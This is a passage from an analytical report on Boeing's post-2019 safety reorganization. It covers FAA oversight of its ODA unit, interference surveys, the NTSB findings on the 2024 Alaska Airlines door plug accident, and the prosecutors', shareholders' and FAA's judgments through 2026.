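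The FAA was slow to enforce its own rules. In September 2022 it gave companies 90 days to submit revised manuals, and Boeing met the deadline. The FAA then took more than two months to tell Boeing that its changes were inadequate. Less than a week later, FAA managers asked for more time to approve the manual. A year after introducing the rules, the agency added another stage of review, extending its internal deadline from 30 to 75 days. Even 75 days is less than a quarter of the time it had taken to close the 14 cases.

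During a year-long investigation, a unit member who complained could receive another appraisal, lose an assignment or leave the company. Coworkers may also conclude that complaining achieves nothing. Such a slow investigation gives the person who complained little protection, though a faster one would not guarantee a fair result.

The 34 cases show a failure to resolve complaints, but they are weak evidence about how much interference took place, because the auditors did not report how many of the 14 closed allegations the FAA had upheld.

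The survey and audit figures suggest that many people who perceive interference never make a formal allegation. In the 2022 survey, 13.9 percent of roughly 710 respondents, or about 100 people, perceived interference in a single year, while the auditors' 34 cases covered at least two years. Some respondents may have settled their concerns informally or decided they were minor, but others may have been among the quarter who feared retaliation.

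In August 2023, FAA officials began a request to let Boeing's unit members resume issuing airworthiness certificates for individual 737 and 787 airplanes. The auditors found that the managers involved did not know about the open allegations, even though the FAA had put its Boeing oversight groups under the same reporting structure five months earlier.

FAA managers also told the auditors that unit members were most likely to face undue pressure during the final inspection, because the airworthiness certificate is the last thing Boeing needs before delivering an airplane. Boeing could previously present an airplane for inspection at any time, which could leave unit members too little time to inspect it before a scheduled delivery. When FAA inspectors took over, the agency required Boeing to schedule inspections in advance, which protected inspectors from some of the pressure without changing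 who they reported to.

The FAA accepted all 16 of the auditors' recommendations. It promised that by March 2025 it would enforce the requirement for detailed reports, and that by September 2025 it would assess how its repeated policy changes had affected delays. It is unclear whether the FAA met those dates.

### Progress on the panel's recommendations

The expert panel made 53 recommendations: 44 for Boeing alone, seven for the FAA alone and two for both. It gave Boeing six months to produce an action plan and asked the FAA to set up a team to monitor progress. The FAA promised to ensure Boeing addressed the recommendations comprehensively, according to Koenig (2024).

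Boeing sent the FAA a set of actions in 2024 and later said that all were complete or substantially underway. It described them in four broad groups, without matching them to the panel's recommendations or separating finished work from work in progress. Its statement therefore does not establish that it had satisfied every recommendation. No independent tally appears to be public.

Boeing clearly made some changes in response to the panel. It added unit members to replace those retiring and said it had improved its pipeline of future members. It also stopped assigning Speak Up reports to the submitter's direct manager. The panel had warned that managers might investigate complaints from employees whose pay they controlled.

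Employees submitted 220 percent more Speak Up reports in 2024 than in 2023. On its current safety web page, Boeing says that the number nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025 and sees this as a sign of growing trust. That may be right, particularly since the panel had found that employees distrusted the system's anonymity, but the door plug accident and new training also gave people more reason to report problems. The total covers all kinds of safety, quality and compliance concerns, so it is weak evidence about unit members.

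In its April 2024 memo, the union SPEEA (2024) said it was waiting for Boeing's answer to a proposed partnership that would help ensure proper investigations and protect employees from retaliation. It was considering running its own whistleblower training instead.

Boeing completed its first full year with unit members reporting to leaders of engineering disciplines, according to its 2025 safety report. At least for engineers, this addresses the panel's complaint that the structure had not been put into practice. The report does not mention whether Boeing had updated all the old procedures or changed how it used salary decisions and furlough rankings.

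Boeing (2026) now uses a single company-wide score to set annual incentive pay for more than 100,000 employees. If this applies to a unit member, delaying one program should affect her bonus less than it would under a score for that program alone. But performance ratings still affect employees' rewards, and the immediate raise in SPEEA's October 2026 contract does not change who writes the ratings.

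Interference is also not among the six safety indicators that Boeing monitors most closely, which concern employee proficiency, parts shortages, rework, unfinished jobs and defects. By contrast, Boeing's ethics office publishes how many requests for investigation it receives and what percentage it substantiates. Boeing could publish the same figures for interference complaints without identifying the people involved.

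Boeing states on its web page that employees "are not retaliated against for speaking up", and cites a policy that prohibits retaliation. Federal rules already required Boeing to protect unit members in 2021, when the FAA interviewed them. Don Ruhmann was more cautious when Aerospace America asked him in a 2026 interview how he measured cultural progress. He replied that it was "hard to measure until you get out and actually feel it and see it".

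### Whether interference has fallen

Boeing has repeated the outside survey each year since 2022. Together with the 2019 survey, the published results are:

| Year | Sent to | Response rate | Perceived interference | Worried about retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 1,000 | 60% | 40.1% | 37.1% |
| 2022 | about 1,000 | 71% | 13.9% | 24.1% |
| 2023 | not stated | not stated | 12.1% | not stated |
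| 2024 | more than 900 | 67% | 8.9% | not stated |
| 2025 | more than 900 | 62% | not stated | not stated |

The largest fall, from 2019 to 2022, is the least reliable. Boeing ran the 2019 survey itself and Integrity Lab designed new questions for 2022, so Aviation Week warned readers about comparing the two. Gates gave the 2019 figure as 44 percent, which adds to the uncertainty about what Boeing had measured.

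The wording of the questions may explain much of the difference. In the 2024 survey, Boeing asked unit members whether they had perceived interference aimed at them in the previous 12 months, and compared the answers with those from 2022 and 2023. The 2016 questionnaire had asked about "potential" undue pressure, with no time limit, and 39 percent agreed. The 2019 result is so close to this that Boeing may have used the same statement. If it did, a person who agreed in 2019 only because of an incident years earlier would have answered no in 2022.

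The unit's work and staff had also changed. The FAA took over issuing airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in November 2019 and for the 787 in February 2022. By the 2022 survey, Boeing's unit members no longer did the task on those airplanes that FAA managers considered most exposed to pressure. Experienced people had also left, perhaps including some who had perceived interference. Either change could have lowered the figure even if managers' behavior had not improved.

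The results from 2022 to 2024 are more comparable because Boeing presents them as answers to the same question. The fall from 13.9 to 8.9 percent, among 600 to 700 respondents, is also larger than chance would usually produce. This decline is the best evidence that unit members' experience improved.

Even so, falling response rates leave some doubt. In a group of 900, the drop from 71 to 67 percent means 36 fewer replies. If all 36 missing people had perceived interference, the 2024 figure would have been about 14 percent, the same as in 2022. That assumption is extreme, but people who distrust Boeing have a good reason not to answer its survey. The 2022 questionnaire asked about location and job function, so an employee at a small site might have worried that the company could identify her.

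The 2025 result is less informative because Boeing announced a "statistically significant improvement" since 2022 but gave no percentage. Perceived interference could have risen from its 2024 level and still been significantly below the 2022 figure.

It is harder to credit the new reporting lines for the improvement, because they had no clear start date. Boeing had begun to group some unit members under certification specialists by August 2022, but some engineers were still reporting to their old supervisors when the panel did its interviews. Other changes during these years could also have contributed. Boeing introduced the ombudsperson and better training, and the FAA assigned its own advisers and tightened the rules on interference.

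Boeing may already have the data for a better comparison, because engineering unit members moved to new supervisors while some inspectors probably stayed in the business unit. If perceived interference fell much more among the engineers, the new reporting line would be a plausible cause. An equal fall in both groups would more likely be due to training, FAA oversight or another change that affected everyone. Boeing has published only overall figures for its own unit members.

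Boeing can also cite a 2024 result in which more than 99 percent of unit members said they knew how to report interference or where to find out. But in 2016, 97 percent said they understood the reporting procedure, and many still feared using it. The share who fear retaliation would be more useful, but Boeing's published results do not include that figure after 2022.

The next surveys could be a harder test because Boeing's unit members again make the final decision before delivery. The FAA returned the authority to issue airworthiness certificates in July 2026, and none of the published results cover a year in which unit members had that full responsibility under the new structure.

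## The 2024 door plug accident and who controlled the factory

The surveys and audits of unit members cover only people who act for the FAA. Most of the people who build Boeing's airplanes have no such role, and the most serious factory failure since the reorganization, which led to the 2024 door plug accident, occurred in their work.

On January 5, 2024, a door plug blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 about six minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The plug is about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high, and fills an opening that airlines use as an emergency exit when they install more seats. The two seats nearest the hole were empty, and all 177 people on board survived, eight of them with minor injuries.

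### How the plug lost its bolts

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents, spent 17 months on the case and published its findings in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). Boeing had delivered the airplane without the four bolts that should have stopped the plug from sliding upward off its fittings. On earlier flights the plug crept upward by fractions of an inch, too little for a pilot to notice on a routine walk around the airplane.

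Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier that built the fuselage, had installed the bolts in Wichita, Kansas. The fuselage reached Boeing's Renton factory on August 31, 2023. The next day, Boeing staff found five faulty rivets in the frame just ahead of the plug. One of Spirit's suppliers had put them in, so Spirit's contractors at Renton had to fix them.

On September 6, a Spirit contractor recorded that he had replaced the rivets, but Boeing's quality staff found they were "just painted over". Spirit then declared the damage acceptable, but Boeing rejected that on September 11. Meanwhile, the airplane kept moving along the production line, and workers installed panels and seats everywhere except near the plug.

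Workers had to remove the bolts and open the plug to reach the rivets. Boeing allowed only its door team to do this. It also required a removal record, an entry in the factory's computer system that cancels the earlier inspection of a part, lists the steps for putting it back, and calls for a new inspection. On September 17, someone left a note in the system for tracking unfinished jobs reminding staff to write the removal record first, but nobody ever wrote one. At seven the next morning, someone added a note that, according to the door manager, a mechanic was opening the door.

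The plug was open by 10:53 that morning. The door team's most experienced member, who usually opened plugs, was on leave for two days. The door manager and four of his team members had logged into the work area, but none of them had ever opened a plug. Nobody who spoke to the NTSB said they knew who had opened it.

Somebody closed the plug early in the evening of September 19, when no door team member was on duty. A photograph that workers texted each other at about 6:39 p.m. shows it shut, with no bolts in the three visible positions. Wall panels then covered it. On September 20, a quality inspector gave the final signoff for the job that included the rivet repair. She told investigators that this meant checking that all the steps had signatures, not looking at the airplane. There was no removal record, so she could not tell from the paperwork that anyone had opened the plug.

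Boeing also missed a simpler chance to catch the mistake. Workers should have marked the earlier inspection steps around the plug as unfinished until the rivets were done. Someone would then have had to look at the area again and might have noticed the empty bolt holes.

### Who managed each step

| Task | Who was responsible | Where they worked |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the rivets | Contractors | Spirit |
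| Arranging access to the rivets | 737 production managers | Commercial Airplanes |
| Opening and closing the plug | Door team | Commercial Airplanes |
| Writing the removal record | Usually the person opening the plug | Commercial Airplanes |
| Giving the final quality signoff | Quality inspector | Commercial Airplanes |
| Issuing the airworthiness certificate | FAA inspectors | FAA |

The NTSB did not identify anyone in this sequence as working for the chief engineer or the Chief Aerospace Safety Office, though it did not trace every reporting line to the top of the company. It described both 737 production and the quality organization as parts of Commercial Airplanes, so the same business unit built the airplane, inspected it, and wrote the instructions for removing parts.

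Production staff escalated the rivet job twice, eventually to a director, because it was holding up the airplane and the tracking system existed to get such jobs finished. There is no sign in the NTSB's account that anyone asked the safety office for help or had reason to think they should.

The FAA had already taken over issuing the 737 MAX's airworthiness certificates, so its own inspectors made the final decision on this airplane, after panels had covered the plug. The accident therefore does not show whether unit members could refuse an approval.

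The 2019 reforms appear to have mostly changed how Boeing designed airplanes and left the business unit in control of the factory. Boeing had moved its engineers under the chief engineer, but not its mechanics or quality inspectors. Its internal auditors also belonged to Commercial Airplanes' quality organization until a month after the accident. In its safety report, Boeing (2025) wrote of extending its safety management system "far beyond our engineering function" into areas including production and the supply chain, which suggests that the system had been strongest in engineering.

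Elizabeth Lund, Boeing's senior vice president of quality, said the door plug was a manufacturing issue, while the earlier crashes had come from an engineering issue. An AIN opinion column (2024) replied that this difference made matters worse, because it meant the weakness in Boeing's safety culture was not limited to one program or process.

Lund's distinction is also a little too neat, because the plug's design partly explains why a mechanic could close it without its bolts and leave it looking secure. After the accident, Boeing and Spirit developed two extra devices to stop the plug from rising even if all four bolts are missing. Workers cannot install the wall panels until the devices are engaged, and the bolts hang from cords when removed. In May 2025, Boeing expected to start fitting this design to new airplanes in 2026.

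Better engineering could therefore also have prevented the accident. But the plug had been in production since at least 2018, before the reorganization, so its design is weak evidence about the chief engineer's new role. The fair criticism is that nobody reconsidered the design once problems with removing parts became familiar.

### A safety system that had not reached the factory

The safety office's responsibility did extend to the factory. Don Ruhmann told Aerospace America that his office was responsible for the company-wide safety management system, which covers production as well as design.

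Boeing had agreed to create such a system in a 2015 settlement with the FAA. The FAA accepted the voluntary version in December 2020, and it began operating in June 2021. But when the plug blew out, Boeing had not fully extended the system to 737 production and was aiming to do so by 2025.

The NTSB interviewed 15 mechanics, inspectors, front-line managers and contractors who worked on the 737 line. None could explain what a safety management system was or what Boeing's safety policy required. Most thought "safety culture" meant preventing injuries at work. The group was small, but the system depended on people in these jobs to report hazards.

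In June 2023, three months before someone opened the door plug, Boeing started a formal risk assessment of how workers removed parts. A similar assessment of training was in progress. Neither had produced its final conclusions and controls when the airplane left the factory. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's safety management system was immature, lacked formal FAA oversight, and "did not proactively identify the risk" that led to the accident. It regarded the two assessments as responses to earlier failures rather than signs that Boeing was finding hazards in advance.

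The FAA was in a poor position to push Boeing to move faster. The DOT Office of Inspector General found in its 2024 audit that the FAA had not assessed whether Boeing's safety management system was effective. Most of the FAA inspectors the NTSB interviewed had not yet taken training on such systems, and the FAA had no guidance for overseeing a voluntary one.

The safety office was responsible for the whole company, but it relied on Commercial Airplanes to put the system into practice. The factory was described as covered by the system, but this made little difference to mechanics who had never heard of it.

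### Ten years of warnings

Boeing had known for at least a decade that workers had trouble with its instructions for removing parts. By September 2023, the instructions were more than 50 pages long, with links to several other documents. They contained more exceptions to the removal record requirement than guidance on when to write a record.

The warnings came from several directions:

- Boeing substantially revised the instructions 11 times between 2013 and 2023, after audits, employee reports and FAA findings.
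- From 2018 to 2023, the instructions came up in 16 compliance cases with the FAA. Boeing disclosed nine of these itself.
- In November 2021, internal auditors linked unauthorized removals on the 737 line to poor review of work instructions.
- Boeing sent employees 12 alerts about the instructions between 2020 and 2023, including a reminder about documentation two months before the plug lost its bolts.
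- Employees submitted 35 reports about the instructions through Speak Up between January 2019 and April 2024, though some of these may have followed the accident.

A former head of quality told the NTSB that when people failed to follow the instructions, Boeing tried to clarify them or add information. Over time, these changes made the instructions harder to use. Boeing kept revising them without asking whether mechanics could realistically follow them.

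The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to provide the training, guidance and oversight that factory workers needed to follow the removal process consistently. It named the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing factor. The FAA had accepted each of Boeing's corrections even though the problem kept returning. In the year to September 2023, FAA inspectors recorded 68 alleged violations at Renton, none of which specifically mentioned the removal instructions.

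The plug was closed during the second shift, but FAA inspectors rarely audited outside the first shift from Monday to Friday, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said the safety deficiencies "should have been evident" to both Boeing and the FAA, CBS News reported.

### What a different reporting line could have changed

Most of the immediate causes had little to do with reporting lines. Even if the inspector who gave the final signoff had worked for the safety office, her file would still have had no record of the door plug's removal, and she would still have needed a procedure that required her to check the airplane itself.

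Boeing's quality staff were also independent enough to reject bad work they could see, despite being part of the business unit. They twice refused to accept the rivets, even though each refusal prolonged a job that was already hindering the production managers.

Training was a clearer weakness. Boeing gave new door team members no list of tasks to master and kept no record of what they had practiced. They learned by watching colleagues, mostly on routine jobs, and opening a plug was rare. Boeing's records show that workers at Renton opened plugs on only six airplanes from 2022 until the accident airplane, while the factory was building at least 30 airplanes a month. Of the five door team members interviewed, four had worked on 737 doors for less than two years.

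The company had lost many experienced people when it cut production after the MAX crashes and then during the pandemic. In 2022 it began hiring quickly to raise output, and many recruits had never worked in manufacturing. The head of the 737 program estimated that the share of employees with more than ten years' experience had fallen over a decade from about half to 25 to 30 percent.

It is hard to tell how often workers removed parts without a record. Boeing searched its files and found 62 openings or removals of door plugs since 2018, all with proper removal records. But such a search would probably miss an unrecorded opening, as it would have missed this one. The inspections after the accident are better evidence. Operators checked nearly all of the 171 airplanes covered by the FAA's emergency order, and the NTSB reported that every plug inspected had its bolts. This suggests that leaving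 out all four bolts was very unusual, but it does not show that Boeing's records were reliable for other parts.

Reporting lines matter more for the earlier decisions about how fast to hire and how quickly to raise production. The NTSB found that Boeing never assessed the risks of relying on a less experienced workforce. Boeing's review of its readiness to build more airplanes mainly covered things that could limit output, such as the supply of parts and workers. A safety officer with the authority to require a proper assessment before production rose could have asked who would do unusual jobs when the few experts were away.

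Boeing's chief financial officer admitted after the accident that for years "we prioritized the movement of the airplane through the factory" over doing the work right. The DOT Office of Inspector General quoted the remark in its audit. The remark is strong evidence of the company's priorities, since executives rarely volunteer such admissions, but it does not establish that a manager told anyone to close the plug without its bolts.

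The NTSB could not determine how much pressure there was on the production line. Several workers mentioned pressure, but most considered it a normal part of meeting deadlines, and none said anyone had pushed them to do work beyond their abilities. A few feared reprisal for speaking up. The agency had prepared a larger survey for October 2024, but a seven-week machinists' strike intervened. It then dropped the survey because the answers would no longer reflect conditions in September 2023.

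The accident gives only moderate support to the case for separating safety from production. It shows that the safety office had not extended its work to the factory, which left a well-known problem with the people who had failed to fix it. It does not show that the bolts would have been reinstalled if the mechanics or inspectors had reported to a different manager. Clearer instructions, a second trained specialist, or a check behind the panel would each have been more likely to prevent the error.

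In a statement attached to the report, NTSB member Michael Graham doubted that Boeing's systems at the time could have caught this type of error, even if workers had documented the removal and reinstalled the bolts on this particular airplane.

### Factory changes since 2024

Boeing revised the removal instructions in June 2024 and added training on when to write a removal record. Only people who have completed that training can now start a record in the computer system. This should reduce mistakes in the records, but it could also make an untrained worker less likely to record a removal.

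New door team members must now watch each listed task, do it with help, and then do it ten times under supervision. This works well for ordinary doors. But if the list includes opening a plug, opening plugs on six airplanes in almost two years would not give a team of 24 nearly enough practice. Boeing would need to use a mock-up or open plugs just for training.

A procedure called "move ready" limits managers' freedom to keep production moving more directly than any other change. An airplane may not go to the next position in the factory until workers have finished certain important jobs, unless staff assess the safety risk and have a plan to control it. In September 2023, the accident airplane went from the first few positions to the last with its rivets still unrepaired. If the repair counted as one of the important jobs, the new procedure would have required someone to consider whether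 that was safe. The NTSB did not explain who approves exceptions. If the managers responsible for deliveries approve them, they have to consider the risk more carefully but still make the decision.

Boeing also added inspections at nine critical points in building the 737 and began requiring Spirit to get its approval before shipping a fuselage. More than 70,000 employees discussed quality and safety during pauses in production. From these and smaller meetings, executives learned more about workers' concerns over training and the removal process, and Boeing used those concerns in its risk assessments.

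Some of the new checks involve people outside Commercial Airplanes. The safety office gained the internal auditors and helped model the risks of building more 737s. Boeing, the machinists' union and the FAA also set up a committee to review certain safety concerns that union members report through Speak Up, according to Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* (2024). The committee is an improvement for mechanics who doubt that a production manager will take their concerns seriously. But the mechanics and quality inspectors appear to have stayed in Commercial Airplanes.

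Boeing and the FAA refined the six main safety indicators that Boeing uses to judge whether the factory is improving. They include total rework hours per airplane in final assembly and the number of unfinished jobs when an airplane leaves the factory.

These indicators are sensible, and the FAA's involvement makes it harder for Boeing to choose only flattering ones. But the NTSB listed them without values, and Boeing does not appear to have published defect or rework figures that could be compared with 2023. The public therefore knows much more about what Boeing has changed than about whether its airplanes now leave the factory with fewer defects.

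In June 2025, Homendy said that Kelly Ortberg had made many safety improvements but that more needed to be done (OPB, 2025). Graham counted at least 20 actions by Boeing and believed it was working to improve safety culture throughout its commercial business. Both had studied the accident closely, which gives their opinions some weight, but these are opinions rather than measurements. The NTSB wanted more evidence and recommended that the FAA convene an independent panel to review the safety culture at Commercial Airplanes.

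### Dashboards and job cuts

Ruhmann gave his own warning about measurements at an aviation safety conference in Montreal on November 10, 2026, while Boeing was increasing its output of important commercial models. He said that relying only on dashboards and reports "is where you might get disconnected", because difficult information usually comes up first on the factory floor (Reuters, *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information*, 2026).

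The door plug is an example of what he meant. A dashboard could have shown the rivet repair as late and then as finished, but not that the bolts were missing, because nobody had entered their removal in the system. A person who walked past the open plug on September 18 and asked who was responsible for closing it might have learned more than from any of the six indicators.

Ruhmann also said that employees will keep reporting problems if they feel heard, respected and "protected". That will be harder to achieve while they are worried about their jobs. The day before he spoke, Commercial Airplanes announced that it would cut 5 percent of its workforce to match a more gradual increase in output.

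A slower increase in production should make the factory safer, since workers will have more time to learn unusual tasks and correct mistakes. The safety risk of the job cuts depends on who leaves, and Reuters did not report which jobs would go or whether Boeing had assessed that risk. After the last large reductions, the 737 door team depended on one person who knew how to open a plug, and he was on leave when the factory needed one opened.

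## How prosecutors, shareholders and the FAA judged the reorganization

In January 2021, a little over a year after Boeing announced the reorganization, federal prosecutors gave the company formal credit for it. They charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States but agreed to defer the prosecution for three years while it met certain conditions.

The crime, much narrower than the failures behind the crashes, was deceiving the FAA group that sets pilot training requirements. Two of Boeing's technical pilots had misled the group about MCAS, the software that pushed the nose down on both flights.

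### What the prosecutors credited

The Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* listed the steps Boeing had taken since the offense. These included forming a safety committee on the board, creating Product and Services Safety to "strengthen and centralize the safety-related functions", and having all engineers "report through the Company's chief engineer rather than to the business units".

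Boeing had also moved its technical pilots under the chief engineer, grouped them with its flight test team, and set new rules for how they communicate with regulators. Of all the changes in the reorganization, this one was most directly related to the crime. Boeing had promised airlines that pilots would need no simulator training to fly the MAX, and a technical pilot who told the FAA everything about MCAS might have put that promise at risk. After the move, the technical pilots' managers no longer worked for the business unit that had made the promise.

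The reorganization had little effect on the fine. Prosecutors started with $243.6 million, the amount Boeing had saved by avoiding full simulator training. They then calculated a culpability score under the federal sentencing guidelines. Boeing began with five points, gained two for its size and the involvement of someone with substantial authority, and lost two for cooperating and accepting responsibility. The final score of five meant a fine of one to two times the starting amount, or $243.6 million to $487.2 million.

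None of those points depended on how Boeing organized its engineers. The reorganization could only have influenced where prosecutors set the fine within the range, and they chose the minimum. It therefore reduced the fine by at most $243.6 million, and probably by less, since prosecutors also considered the company's cooperation and past misconduct. It may have benefited Boeing more by helping it avoid a conviction, but prosecutors did not weight each factor separately. The fine was about a tenth of the $2.5 billion total. Most of the rest was compensation for airlines, and $500 million was for the families of people who died.

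The reorganization mattered even less to the decision not to require an independent monitor, an outsider who would have checked Boeing's compliance. The Justice Department gave four main reasons:

- The misconduct was not widespread, and senior management had not facilitated it.
- Other Boeing employees had told different FAA officials about the expanded role of MCAS.
- Boeing had improved its compliance program and internal controls.
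- The company had agreed to report to prosecutors.

The third reason might indirectly include the new safety organization, but prosecutors did not name it there. They also did not need to find that it worked, because if two pilots had committed the fraud largely on their own, prosecutors could consider a repeat unlikely without deciding whether a program manager could still pressure an engineer.

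### The breach and the end of the criminal case

The agreement's three-year term was due to end on January 7, 2024, two days after the door plug accident. That May, the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to design, implement and enforce a program to prevent and detect fraud throughout its operations. This account comes from *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the department's public history of the case.

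The breach concerned Boeing's compliance program. According to a legal analysis published by JD Supra, the central failure was that Boeing had not built anti-fraud controls into its quality and safety functions. Prosecutors did not accuse Boeing of abandoning the central safety organization or returning engineers to the business units.

Boeing could centralize the work of safety engineers, who look for ways an airplane could fail, and still be poor at catching fraud, such as an inspector signing for a check nobody did. The breach is therefore evidence of a gap in the reforms, but it doesn't show whether the new reporting lines worked.

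Under a plea agreement that the Justice Department (2024) submitted in July 2024, Boeing would have pleaded guilty, served probation and accepted an independent monitor. Prosecutors had considered a monitor unnecessary three years earlier. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the agreement that December as contrary to the public interest. He objected to how the department would choose the monitor and to the court's small role in supervising Boeing, not to the company's structure.

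Prosecutors and Boeing signed a non-prosecution agreement in May 2025. The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court that later heard the families' challenge, described the agreement's conditions as $1.1 billion in fines and remedial actions. The $1.1 billion included $455 million that Boeing had to spend on its own compliance, safety and quality programs. Boeing also had to hire a compliance consultant but would not have a monitor.

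O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. He disagreed with the government's claim that dismissal served the public interest, but believed he had no authority to refuse. Some of the families then asked the Fifth Circuit to intervene. It turned them down in March 2026 and in May declined to rehear the case. Its decision formally took effect on June 18. The Justice Department's case history, updated on July 24, lists no later proceedings.

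The Justice Department had agreed to seek dismissal "without prejudice", which ordinarily lets prosecutors bring a charge again. No court ruled on whether the reorganization had worked, because there was no trial and the appeals court held that the law on victims' rights gave it no power to review the substance of the dismissal.

### The shareholder settlement

Boeing shareholders, led by pension funds from New York and Colorado, sued the directors on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to Boeing. They argued that before the crashes the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and no regular way of hearing about safety problems. In September 2021, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Delaware Court of Chancery allowed the main claim against the directors to proceed.

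The parties settled that November, and the court approved the terms in February 2022. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and the directors admitted no wrongdoing. Boeing agreed to:

- add a director with experience in aerospace, engineering or product safety, and keep at least three such directors on the board
- keep the jobs of chief executive and board chair separate
- create the ombudsperson program for unit members

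The settlement addressed the shareholders' complaint that the board had no proper system for overseeing safety by requiring Boeing to maintain parts of one. It did not change the chief engineer's authority or decide who would supervise unit members.

The main terms also did not require Boeing to show results. Boeing could comply with the ombudsperson requirement even if every unit member was too afraid to use the program. The shareholders could have asked for annual figures on how many unit members perceived interference or feared retaliation, and Boeing was about to collect those figures in its May 2022 survey.

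### The FAA's decisions

The FAA had to make more practical judgments than the prosecutors or shareholders, because it was deciding which tasks Boeing could safely do. Its main decisions since 2019 were:

| Date | Decision | Stated reason | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Keep the authority to issue certificates for new 737 MAX airplanes | The MAX's return to service after the crashes | Confidence after the crashes |
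| February 2022 | Take over certificates for the 787 | Production quality problems | Quality |
| May 2022 | Renew Boeing's ODA for three years | Improvements still needed, including on interference and independence | Independence and competence |
| January 2024 | Allow no increase in 737 MAX production | Quality control problems | Quality |
| May 2025 | Renew the ODA for three years | Improvements in "most areas" | Independence and competence |
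| September 2025 | Let Boeing issue certificates every other week | A review of production quality | Quality |
| October 2025 | Raise the production limit from 38 to 42 a month | Reviews of the production lines | Quality |
| May 2026 | Support an increase to 47 a month | Reviews of the production lines | Quality |
| July 2026 | Let Boeing issue all 737 MAX and 787 certificates | Similar findings by Boeing and the FAA | Quality, and indirectly independence |

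Only the two ODA renewals were explicitly about independence.

### Two short renewals

In 2021 the FAA fined Boeing $1.2 million for structuring its ODA unit improperly and putting undue pressure on the unit's members, according to AirlineGeeks' *FAA Renews Program Allowing Boeing to Carry Out Agency Tasks* (2025).

In 2022, Boeing asked to renew the authorization for five years, the standard term. Ian Won, who managed the FAA's Boeing oversight office, approved three. He told the company that the FAA would review its progress on interference, independence, corrective actions, procedures, self-audits and its safety management system. He expected "verification and confirmation of effective implementation" before the next renewal.

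Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees aviation, wrote to the FAA in April 2025, two months before the authorization was due to expire. In the letter, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), she quoted Won's letter and asked for an analysis of whether Boeing had met his conditions.

In May the FAA granted another three years, starting on June 1. The agency said in a statement quoted by AirlineGeeks that it had monitored whether Boeing had adopted policies against interference, whether the unit could audit itself and follow up on the results, and whether the unit could "complete projects independently".

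This was weaker evidence than Won had asked for, because a company can have a good policy against interference while its managers ignore it. The phrase about completing projects could also mean either working without pressure from Boeing or working without much help from the FAA. The FAA did not name the areas that had not improved, or say how it had weighed the 20 interference allegations that the inspector general had found unresolved the previous year.

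The second short renewal suggests that the FAA still did not regard Boeing as an ordinary ODA holder. The agency saw enough progress to continue the arrangement but chose to review it again in 2028 instead of 2030.

### Who issues the airworthiness certificates

An airworthiness certificate covers one airplane, so the inspection for it could not have revealed the flaw in MCAS, which was part of the approved design. But after the crashes, the FAA kept the authority to issue these certificates for all newly built MAX airplanes and reviewed each one in person.

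FAA officials first tried to return the authority in August 2023, citing steady improvement in Boeing's quality, but senior officials had not yet approved the request when the door plug blew out. The inspector general later found that the agency's own data contradicted the claim of improvement, because inspectors were finding more problems per inspection. The inspector general recommended that the FAA set specific, measurable criteria for Boeing to meet before regaining the authority, and the agency promised to set them by September 30, 2025.

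The partial return began one day before that deadline. The FAA (2025) said the return followed a thorough review of production quality, but did not publish any criteria or Boeing's results against them. Boeing and the FAA then issued certificates in alternating weeks. After eight months of data, the FAA concluded that its findings and Boeing's were comparable, and it returned the authority in full on July 20, 2026.

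The alternating weeks were a sensible test, and they tested independence better than the FAA's stated reason suggests. If managers had been pressing unit members to overlook defects, Boeing's weeks should have produced fewer findings than the FAA's. The same factories built the airplanes in all of the weeks, so a large difference would have been hard to explain any other way.

But the FAA did not publish the number of airplanes or findings, so outsiders can't tell how small a difference the comparison could have detected. Everyone involved also knew the agency was comparing the results, which gave managers a strong reason not to interfere with unit members. And the two groups' results could have matched because both missed the same defects. FAA inspectors had missed a defect before, when they certified the Alaska Airlines airplane without its bolts.

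The comparison ended when Boeing regained its authority to issue certificates. The FAA could restore some of the comparison's value by issuing the certificates itself for an occasional week, without warning.

Letting Boeing certify its own jets as airworthy again has one clear advantage for safety. Bryan Bedford, the FAA's administrator, said inspectors could now spend more time finding defects earlier in production (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). An inspector who sees a fuselage before workers install the panels is much more likely to notice a missing bolt.

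Bedford also told Reuters that he wanted the FAA to be "more collaborative in the decision-making process" without softening its requirements (Shepardson, 2026, *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes*). Collaboration can help the FAA learn about problems sooner, but it could hurt unit members if it means more agreements between Boeing and FAA managers that bypass them. The expert panel had found managers making such agreements.

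### Limits on 737 production

Nineteen days after the door plug accident, the FAA (2024) told Boeing it would not allow any increase in MAX production or any new production lines until the company resolved its quality control problems. This held output to 38 airplanes a month. The following month, Mike Whitaker, then the FAA administrator, ordered Boeing to write a comprehensive plan to improve safety and quality. The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) lists both actions and describes the plan as necessary to "reset the safety culture".

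The FAA did not raise the production limit for almost 21 months. During that time, Kelly Ortberg said Boeing would not speed up unless its performance showed that production was stable, Fortune (2025) reported. The FAA raised the limit to 42 a month in October 2025. Boeing tested its production system at 47 a month before the FAA's final review for the next increase, according to AviationPros.

Boeing's new safety structure plays a part in decisions to raise production. Stephanie Pope, the head of Commercial Airplanes, said in July 2026 that the company used its safety management system and a safety risk assessment to judge when it was ready for a higher rate. But she also described the next target as settled, saying "Once we get to 47, we'll go to 52". Both remarks appear in *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026).

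The production limit, imposed from outside the company, is probably the clearest example since 2019 of someone holding back a Boeing program for safety. There is no public case of the Chief Aerospace Safety Office preventing a production increase.

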